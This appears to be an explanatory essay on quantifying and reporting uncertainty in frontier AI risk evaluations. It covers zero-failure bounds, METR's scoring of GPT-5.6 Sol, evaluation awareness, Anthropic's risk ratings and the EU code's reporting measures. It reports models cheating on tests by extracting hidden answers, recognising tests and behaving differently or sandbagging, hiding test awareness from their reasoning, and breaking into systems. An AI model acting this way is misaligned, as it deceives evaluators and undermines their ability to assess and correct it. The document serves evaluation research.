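### What does it mean if a model never fails?

In tests of dangerous behaviour, the result is often zero failures. Let *p* now be the probability of failure in one trial. The probability of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

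(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a developer runs 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show this. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

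The trials also have to be independent, and the grader has to catch every failure. If the 3,000 trials are 100 prompts repeated 30 times each, the developer may have learned little about other prompts, and the bound for a new prompt could be nearer 3/100. If the grader notices only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound also applies only to uses that resemble the trials, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for prompts the developer did not try. Data from monitoring after release has similar limits.

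### Can evaluators predict behaviour too rare to see?

Most safety tests sample one or a few answers to each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, none of which used tricks to get around the model's training. When the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Over 10,000 samples, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For the safest of the five models, the rate rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

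Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled from that, and corrected for how much likelier it was than the original to give each harmful answer. For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was a thousandth as likely to give each one. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001, and the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

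The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on fairly small models. They checked it against 10,000 direct samples per request, so there is little evidence that it works for failures too rare to show up in that many samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is weak evidence of the rate when another user words the request differently.

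*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses the variety of requests by using a small test to forecast how often the worst request in a larger set will produce the bad behaviour. The researchers measured how likely each test request was to produce it, then tracked how the highest probability grew as they added requests. Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces the behaviour once in a million samples (10^−6), and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. In their statistical model, it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in requests, to about −2.67 for 10,000 and −1.78 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 samples.

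When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across their tests of the worst request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The method is more useful for showing that a model needs more work than for supporting its release, because a factor of ten can decide whether a risk is acceptable. The forecast also depends on only the ten highest probabilities in the test, and assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers, whereas a determined criminal would.

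### Three answers from the same runs

METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. Measuring the time horizon was difficult because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup.

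METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it was not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result two other ways.

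| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | METR considers the figure far outside the range its tasks can measure |

The interval for METR's usual method, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of the other two estimates. It accounts for the limited number of tasks and runs but not for the choice of scoring rule, which changes the result by a factor of more than 20. A reader who saw only the first row could reasonably think the measurement was much more reliable than it was.

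Every way of scoring attempts in which the model cheated has a problem. The model might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do, though finding the loophole may take skill. Leaving these attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed, which is why that interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

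METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had provided, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable, but it means the conclusion depends very little on the time horizon. Better test environments and clearer instructions might help next time, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

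Graders can also flag misbehaviour that never happened. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and used a language model to check the transcripts for signs of sabotage. The researchers reviewed some of the flagged transcripts by hand, and all of these were false alarms.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 transcripts contain real sabotage, and the grader catches 80% of real cases but wrongly flags 3% of the others. It will flag about 34 transcripts, and only 4 of them will be real. Testing more transcripts won't fix this. People have to check the flagged transcripts to identify the false alarms, and some unflagged ones to look for the case the grader missed.

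### Under-elicitation and the gap to real use

The AISI simulation shows how a test can both understate and overstate danger. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have done better with more, so an attacker with a larger budget might achieve more with the model than AISI did. But the simulation had no active defenders, lacked security tools that real companies often have, and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

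Evaluators can't assume that these two errors cancel out. A larger token budget might help a model little against an alert security team, or it might let the model find a route that is harder to detect. Evaluators have to test these possibilities, and AISI plans simulations with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Failed attempts can also be misleading. Mythos Preview first got stuck in the office computing sections of Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial control systems, so those attempts provide little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

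In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between test results and real use by randomly dividing 153 novices into two groups. One group had internet access, and the other also had leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, the novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

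The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so it would be wrong to report it as showing that the models made no difference.

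The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the statistical model's assumptions.) The estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and the estimate applies to a single task, not an entire weapons project.

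More detailed records show the same pattern. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with language models had got that far. For example, 69% of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. I find these records more informative than the main result, because people who get further today may finish with a better model or more time.

Elicitation was also a problem. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The language models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. The trial is good evidence of what untrained people could do with models from the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence of what a skilled user could do with a current model. The researchers warn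 against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also simplified the work, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

### When the model knows it is being tested

Suppose a model takes unauthorised actions in 10% of real sessions but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 2%. With 10,000 test sessions, the confidence interval would be about 1.7% to 2.3%, far below the real rate of 10%.

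The bias can also go the other way. A model might behave worse in a test because it thinks the simulated actions have no consequences. In a test of ability, it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or it might cheat by using its knowledge that it is being tested. Evaluators therefore can't adjust every result by a standard amount in the cautious direction.

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each. They measured how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model in each company's family did best.

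Measurements of how well models recognize tests also have errors. Questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another and understate its awareness, so Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each. They also found that every model rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. An evaluator who took all the real conversations from Claude would make models look better at recognizing tests than they are.

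Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of cases when it could reason before answering, compared with 17% for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, though the Opus preview was slightly better at identifying tests when asked. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research found a similar fall in such remarks between two OpenAI models, from 43% of samples for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

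A lower rate of remarks about testing may mean that the model thinks about tests less, or only that it mentions them less. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports that Mythos acted as if it knew it was being tested while its written reasoning showed no sign of this. Remarks about testing therefore give only a lower bound on awareness. METR has a similar worry about misconduct in general. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough to be caught, and would be more suspicious of a future model that appeared much better behaved.

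It is less clear how much test awareness changes behaviour. In a forum post, Bharadwaj summarises a study by AISI and the research company Goodfire, which found that models that talk about being tested look safer in tests than they otherwise would. In contrast, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing test awareness in two models did not increase self-preservation in either. The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the behaviour, so evaluators need to measure it for each important test.

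Making tests more realistic can reduce the bias. Souly and colleagues started with Petri, a tool in which one language model simulates the users and computer systems that another model interacts with. They found that it often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake responses, so they copied the tools and working patterns of a real coding assistant. The four models tested could barely distinguish the new system's simulations of ordinary work from real sessions, and the best was right 62% of the time.

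The sabotage tests still looked like tests because the task was suspicious. Few employees ask an assistant for help with research that would give it an obvious reason to cheat. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly concluded that the plausibility of the task matters more than the realism of the setting. Souly and colleagues point out that a suspicious task may do little harm if it would also look like a test in real use, since the test would then still be representative. That argument fails if some other clue lets the model tell the test from real use.

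Petri can also rewind a conversation when the model says it is being tested, then try a different approach. This helps to find a convincing version, but the final conversation then shows less test awareness than the whole process did. Souly and colleagues therefore reported test awareness for the last version, for any version, and as an average over all versions.

Another approach is to change the model's internal activity. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write a certain kind of code annotation more often in tests than in real use. They then suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, using a direction in its internal activity that they had found before this training. The model behaved in tests as it would have in real use. The researchers knew how the model would behave in real use because they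 had created the difference themselves, but evaluators of a commercial model do not know this.

Suppression is also hard to verify. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that what they represent internally, what they say and how they respond to steering do not reliably match. A model may therefore still recognise tests after an evaluator stops it from mentioning them. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different kinds of thoughts about testing affect behaviour differently, so evaluators should report which kinds occur and how often, rather than simply aim for a lower total.

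Sometimes an evaluator has to admit that a test was inconclusive. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research said that Claude Opus 4.6's strong awareness of being tested was a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. Good behaviour in such tests is then weak evidence of safety, so the developer has to rely more on limiting the model's access and monitoring what it does.

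## How is the uncertainty of the overall risk judgement reported?

A developer's test results, and the doubts about them, go into one overall judgement of risk. Managers, regulators and customers often read only that judgement. Its form matters because two assessors with very different beliefs can write the same sentence, and these readers cannot tell which belief it expresses.

### The forms in use

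Suppose a team estimates the chance that, in the coming year, someone will use its model in a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage. Its middle estimate is 0.4%, and it is 90% confident that the true figure lies between 0.08% and 2%. The team could report this uncertainty in several ways.

| Form | Example | What a reader can infer | What a reader cannot infer |
|---|---|---|---|
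| A word | "The risk is low" | The team considers it smaller than risks it calls moderate | The probability, the damage or the period |
| A matrix | "Unlikely, high impact" | Probability and severity, each within a band | Where in each band the risk lies |
| A probability range | "0.08% to 2% in the next year" | Whether the risk could exceed a given limit | Which values in the range are more likely |
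| A full distribution | "Middle 0.4%, average 0.65%, 5% chance of more than 2%" | How likely the risk is to exceed any limit | Whether the assumptions behind it are right |
| A level of confidence | "Low risk, with medium confidence" | How well the team thinks the evidence supports the rating | How likely the attack is |
| "Cannot rule out" | "We cannot rule out that the model makes such attacks feasible" | The evidence was not reassuring enough | Whether the team thinks this has a 2% or a 60% chance of being true |

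Reporting the overall risk only as a word, such as "low", gives the least information, and the missing information can change the decision. For example, a 1% chance of catastrophe in one year may sound tolerable, but the same chance every year adds up to almost 10% over a decade.

A risk matrix separates probability from severity, but its cells can be wide. If "unlikely" means 1% to 10% and "high impact" means $100 million to $1 billion, two risks in the same cell can differ in expected harm by a factor of 100. A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. A 9% chance of $900 million in damage is "unlikely", while an 11% chance of $110 million falls in the next probability band up. The matrix rates the second risk as worse, although its expected harm is only about a seventh as large.

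A range is more useful if the team states how confident it is that the true value lies within it. Readers also need to know which sources of uncertainty the range covers. A confidence interval for a test score covers only sampling error, while a range for the overall risk should also allow for weak elicitation, missing scenarios and safeguards that fail.

For a decision about a single release, the most useful figure in a distribution is usually the average. An assessor who thinks the probability of an attack is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% should act as if it were 1%.

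Confidence is separate from probability here, as in a safety case, so "low risk, low confidence" is much less reassuring than "low risk, high confidence".

### Probability words with fixed meanings

Other fields have tried to keep the convenience of describing uncertainty in words by attaching numbers to those words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, does this in its guidance to authors, and US intelligence agencies do it in Intelligence Community Directive 203, their standard for analysts.

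| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term on the scale | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") | 1–5% ("almost no chance") |

US intelligence analysts call an event with a 60% chance "likely", but the IPCC calls it "about as likely as not". Both report confidence separately from probability. The IPCC bases confidence on the strength of the evidence and the agreement among experts. The US intelligence directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

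Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described an early case of this confusion in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). An intelligence estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Giving probability words fixed definitions does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave people sentences from an IPCC report and found that they took the probabilities to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in a later study across 24 countries. Readers in that study came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word, which adds only a few characters.

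An AI developer could not adopt either scale unchanged, because both are too coarse at the low end. On the IPCC scale, a one-in-200 risk and a one-in-a-million risk are both "exceptionally unlikely", but a developer might reasonably accept the second and refuse the first. A useful vocabulary for catastrophic risks would need a separate term for each power of ten, so it would be simpler to write the number.

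### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has the most regular system for reporting overall risk. It introduced Risk Reports in February 2026 with version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which also dropped an earlier pledge to pause. Under version 3.1 (2026), it publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those already covered.

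For each threat, Anthropic describes the evidence about its models and safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. It also gives an overall assessment, explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and records where its practice has departed from the previous report. It still publishes separate system cards for individual models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund consider the overall assessment and the reasons for proceeding to be the main additions, but warn that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

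Anthropic distinguishes absolute risk from marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. Suppose a developer's model creates a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe each year, but withdrawing it would lower the total risk by only 0.1 percentage points because most of the people who might misuse it would switch to a competitor. The absolute risk is 0.5% and the marginal risk is 0.1%. A reader who sees only the marginal figure could badly underestimate the danger, so Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, as well as from the chief executive.

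The reporting schedule can leave readers relying on old evidence. The August 2026 report describes the situation as of 15 July, about a month before it was published. If the next report took the full six months, the evidence would be about seven months old by then. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a discussion of any new public model significantly more capable than those in the latest report. It also publishes one within 30 days of recognising that an internal model poses significant new risks.

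thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes Anthropic as unusually open about its doubts in its August report. Much of that report's argument about misalignment depends on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic admits that this claim may be wrong and that many of its other claims would then fail. It also says that the probabilities for automated research are hard to assess and that its staff do not agree on a specific likelihood. Reporting this disagreement is more informative than averaging their views, although a range covering everyone's estimates would be better still.

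thezvi's complaint is that the doubts often have no effect. At several points, he argues, Anthropic concedes a version of an objection and then keeps its conclusion. A reader can check for this by asking how the rating would differ if the doubt were absent. If the answer is that it wouldn't, the company has disclosed the doubt but has not used it.

### What changed when "very low" became "low"?

Anthropic rated misalignment risk as "very low" for most of a year. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) used almost the same words. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* on Mythos Preview (April 2026) still rated the risk very low but said it was higher than for earlier models, an increase that the rating alone would not have shown.

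In August Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic (2026) had introduced Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but thezvi found no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". Outsiders can therefore tell that the rating went up, but not whether Anthropic thinks the risk doubled or became a hundred times larger.

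According to thezvi, Anthropic changed its risk rating to "low" because it had become less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise a risk estimate even when the best guess, as apparently happened here, has not moved.

Suppose, for illustration, that the middle estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and that the assessor is 95% confident that this is right to within a factor of 10. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, the average is about 2 in 10,000. Now suppose an unexpected incident widens the uncertainty to a factor of 100 but leaves the middle estimate unchanged.

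| | Uncertain by a factor of 10 | Uncertain by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average | About 2 in 10,000 | About 16 in 10,000 |
| Chance that the true figure is above 1% | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40 |

The average rises about eightfold because the true value can now be much higher than the assessor thought but can never fall below zero. A single decision depends on the average, so an assessor in this position should report a higher risk.

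The summer's incidents were a plausible reason for such doubt. thezvi points out that Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its own models only after the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. This matters to the safety argument, which relies on the company noticing bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the company's own incidents, and one during British government tests, partly to alignment failures, including motivated reasoning by the models.

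A simpler reason to doubt that the arguments supported "very low" is that Anthropic rates one part of the risk, from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers, as "low". As thezvi notes, the total cannot be lower than one of its parts. "Low" may have meant different things in the two ratings. With numbers, the problem would have been obvious to anyone who added them up.

A second change in the August report is more troubling because it concerns a rating that was wrong when Anthropic published it. thezvi reports that the company retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low" in its chapter on chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company also disclosed in that chapter that the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors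 rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

The February assessors had mistakenly assumed that a safeguard was switched on. No test of the model would have revealed this, and a range based on test results would not have covered it. The range has to include the chance of such mistakes, which is best estimated from how often they have happened before. METR (2026) had separately concluded that the February report did not adequately support another of its "very low" ratings, the one for automated research.

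Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its rating publicly. Version 3.1 of its policy makes such honesty easier because it attaches no automatic consequence to either rating. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because burdensome measures would follow. The disadvantage of the new policy is that a worse rating does not by itself require anyone to act.

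### Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

OpenAI handles some of its uncertainty by choosing the more cautious category. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and other tools on its own, as High in biology and chemistry, and turned on the safeguards for High models. It did so even though it said in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI took the same approach in August 2026 when it warned that Astra might be Critical.

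This is best understood as a rule for making decisions under doubt. Let *q* be the probability that the model has really crossed the threshold, *L* the expected harm that the safeguards would prevent if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if

*q* × *L* > *C*, or *q* > *C* / *L*

If the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an expected $1 billion of harm, they are worthwhile whenever *q* is above 2%, so waiting for proof would be a serious mistake. If they cost $200 million because they stop valuable research, and the harm is the same, they are worthwhile only when *q* is above 20%. A precautionary classification is therefore easier to justify when safeguards are cheap or the harm is very large.

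A reader can infer from such a classification that the developer thought *q* was high enough to act on, but not how high. Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is also a weak statement. An assessor can almost always say it, because a test with no failures never proves that the failure rate is zero.

The phrase would become more informative with a track record. If a company classified ten models as High as a precaution, and later evidence showed that one of them really was, readers could take the phrase to mean a roughly 10% chance. OpenAI's later tests confirmed Astra's rating, so the doubt was justified in that case, but one case is far too few to estimate a rate. ChatGPT agent's safeguards make it harder to tell whether that model was really High, because they are meant to prevent the harm that would show it.

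Precaution could also become routine. Suppose a developer labels its next five models High because it cannot rule that level out, and the fourth actually is High. The label stays the same, so nothing prompts the developer to check whether safeguards that were more than enough for a doubtful case are still adequate, and they may not be. Separate labels for "confirmed" and "precautionary" High ratings would avoid this with almost no extra effort.

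Anthropic has used a different kind of precaution. In February 2026 it determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic can thus classify a model according to what it actually believes and address the doubt through extra scrutiny.

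### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's code commits the developers that sign it to some of these practices. Under Measure 3.4, they must estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk, but they can choose the format. The estimate can be a score such as "moderate", a matrix (in words or in percentages and euros of damage), or a probability distribution. A developer can therefore comply without writing down a number.

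Measure 4.1 adds a safety margin between the assessed risk and the unacceptable level. The margin has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because of weak elicitation. The code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because someone gets round them, turns them off or subverts them.

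The code does not specify the size of the margin, only that it should be "appropriate". Suppose a developer's limit is a 1% chance of severe harm a year and its estimate is 0.1%. It doubles the estimate three times: for improvements over the next six months, for weak elicitation, and for failing safeguards. The result is 0.8%, just inside the limit. If the developer's earlier assessments had typically understated the risk by a factor of three, it should replace the second doubling with a tripling, and the result would be 1.2%, above the limit. The decision then depends on how accurate the developer's past assessments were, which few developers have measured.

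A margin is hard to apply when risk levels are expressed in words. If the estimate is "low" and the limit is "moderate", nobody can say whether the gap is large enough. The code partly avoids this problem by requiring risk tiers to be measurable and based on capabilities, so a developer can leave a margin in test scores. But that margin doesn't show how much room there is for error in the estimates of attackers, damage and safeguards.

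Measure 7.2 is the most useful of the reporting rules. Before a model goes on the market, the developer must explain in detail why its risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A statement such as "The risk is acceptable as long as customers cannot run the model for more than eight hours without supervision" gives a regulator something to check, which "The risk is low" does not. Anthropic's February rating would have been easier to correct if it had included the condition that the biological filters were running on every platform.

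Under Measure 7.3, the developer must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model and connect it to other systems. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Commission's AI Office can use the samples to check whether a test was realistic and sensibly graded.

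Most readers will not see this material, because the full report goes to the AI Office and developers publish only summaries, where necessary. Even a public summary that kept only the estimate and the conditions from Measure 7.2 would be more informative than most of the ratings developers publish today.

### Do safety frameworks imply too much confidence?

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer sharply criticise how developers report uncertainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies dangers from advanced AI, published the essay, though they wrote it in their own names. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood between December 2023 and March 2025.

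Collman and colleagues mainly criticise the companies for treating what they have found as all there is. A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, but the frameworks often use the result as though it were the true level. Collman and colleagues add the missing uncertainty to the companies' own sentences. For example, where Google DeepMind wrote of models that pose a severe risk, they add "we assess to". This makes clear that a model the company has not assessed as posing a severe risk could still be dangerous.

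They make a similar objection to lists of threats. Developers identify and guard against the main routes to catastrophe they can foresee, but this gives little information about routes they did not foresee. For example, suppose the listed routes add up to a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If there is also a 10% chance that the list omits a route with a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the omission adds about 0.5 percentage points, five times as much as everything on the list.

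Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the chance that they have failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, to detect one or to provide adequate safeguards, and then state the total risk they would accept. None of the five frameworks had a process for producing such numbers. Collman and colleagues suspect that the omission is deliberate, because an honest total would look unacceptable.

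The best reply is that a number can imply more confidence than a word. Readers may assume that somebody measured a figure such as 0.3%. A framework is also mainly a plan for what to do when certain evidence appears, so a company may leave a risk out without thinking the risk is zero.

The history of NASA, which Collman and colleagues cite as a mature organisation that publishes its estimates, supports both sides of the debate over numerical estimates. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost. The managers were wildly overconfident even though they had given a number. But because both groups had given numbers, Feynman could see that they disagreed by a factor of 1,000, whereas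 in words both could have called the risk "low".

Developers have addressed part of the essay's criticism since the documents it discusses were written. Anthropic now assesses overall risk, lists reasons its assessment could be wrong, and has raised a rating solely because of uncertainty. The EU code calls for a safety margin. But the objection about lists is still strong. Anthropic's argument about misalignment covers eight routes to harm, and thezvi doubts that addressing those eight is much evidence of safety against a ninth. Anthropic designed its defences with those eight routes in mind, so the eight are a poor sample of the unexpected ones it will face.

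Collman and colleagues anticipate the objection that a numerical estimate would be falsely precise. They would accept a number that is a guess, provided that the developer reports how uncertain it is and revises it as it learns more. This seems right, because a range from 0.01% to 3% would not imply false precision and would show readers that the company had not excluded a 3% chance of catastrophe. A company that considers this range too alarming to publish should ask whether "low" is a fair description of the risk.

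### A finding reported well

The example paragraph below uses the invented cyber risk from the start of this section. The team's 0.4% estimate would be almost impossible to check directly, so the example also includes a forecast that could be proved wrong by monitoring within months.

> If the company releases the model to all paying customers with its current safeguards, the team estimates a 0.4% chance that someone will use it in a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion of damage in the next 12 months. The 90% range is 0.08% to 2%, and the average is 0.65%. These figures exclude attacks that would probably have succeeded without the model. The team has low confidence in the figures because they rely on the opinions of nine specialists and on tests against one simulated network with no active defenders. One specialist thinks the chance is 5%, and the appendix gives her reasons. The team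 doubles the average to 1.3%, because monitoring has typically found twice as much misuse as the team forecast. This exceeds the company's limit of 1% for the average, so the company will release the model only to 200 vetted organisations, for which the same method gives 0.2% after doubling. The team expects no more than three attempts at serious misuse among them in six months. The 0.2% estimate no longer holds if there are more, if anyone steals the weights, or if customers can run the model unsupervised for longer than eight hours.

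## How deep should each assessment go when the model keeps changing?

A full assessment of a frontier model takes weeks. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish one within about a month. In that time, a model in training changes every day, and a released model may gain a new tool, more computing power for each answer or another round of fine-tuning. If a developer started a month-long assessment of each day's checkpoint, it would soon have 30 running at once, and most would finish after it had moved on to a later version.

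Developers mix full assessments, which identify, analyse and judge all the risks, with quick, mostly automated checks. Running full assessments more often is not necessarily safer. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, but in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six. Anthropic explains that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

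### How chemical safety assessors choose

Chemical regulators have a similar problem, because there are too many substances to study each in depth. In 2008, the World Health Organization published guidance that describes four tiers of uncertainty analysis for estimates of how much of a chemical reaches people. The examples in the table concern an invented solvent in drinking water.

| Tier | What the assessor does | Example |
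|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uses cautious default assumptions | Everyone drinks two litres a day at the highest concentration anyone has measured |
| 1 | Describes each source of uncertainty in words | Most samples date from summer, so winter levels could be higher |
| 2 | Calculates with low and high values | Daily intake is between 0.5 and 12 micrograms per kilogram of body weight |
| 3 | Calculates with probability distributions | About 1% of people take in more than 10 micrograms per kilogram |

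An assessor moves up a tier only if the lower one cannot settle the decision. Suppose the safe limit is 10 micrograms per kilogram a day and the highest measured concentration is 120 micrograms per litre. A 60-kilogram adult who drinks two litres a day takes in 4 micrograms per kilogram, so the assessor can stop. At 450 micrograms per litre, the same calculation gives 15, which is above the limit and justifies more work, though it does not prove that anyone is in danger.

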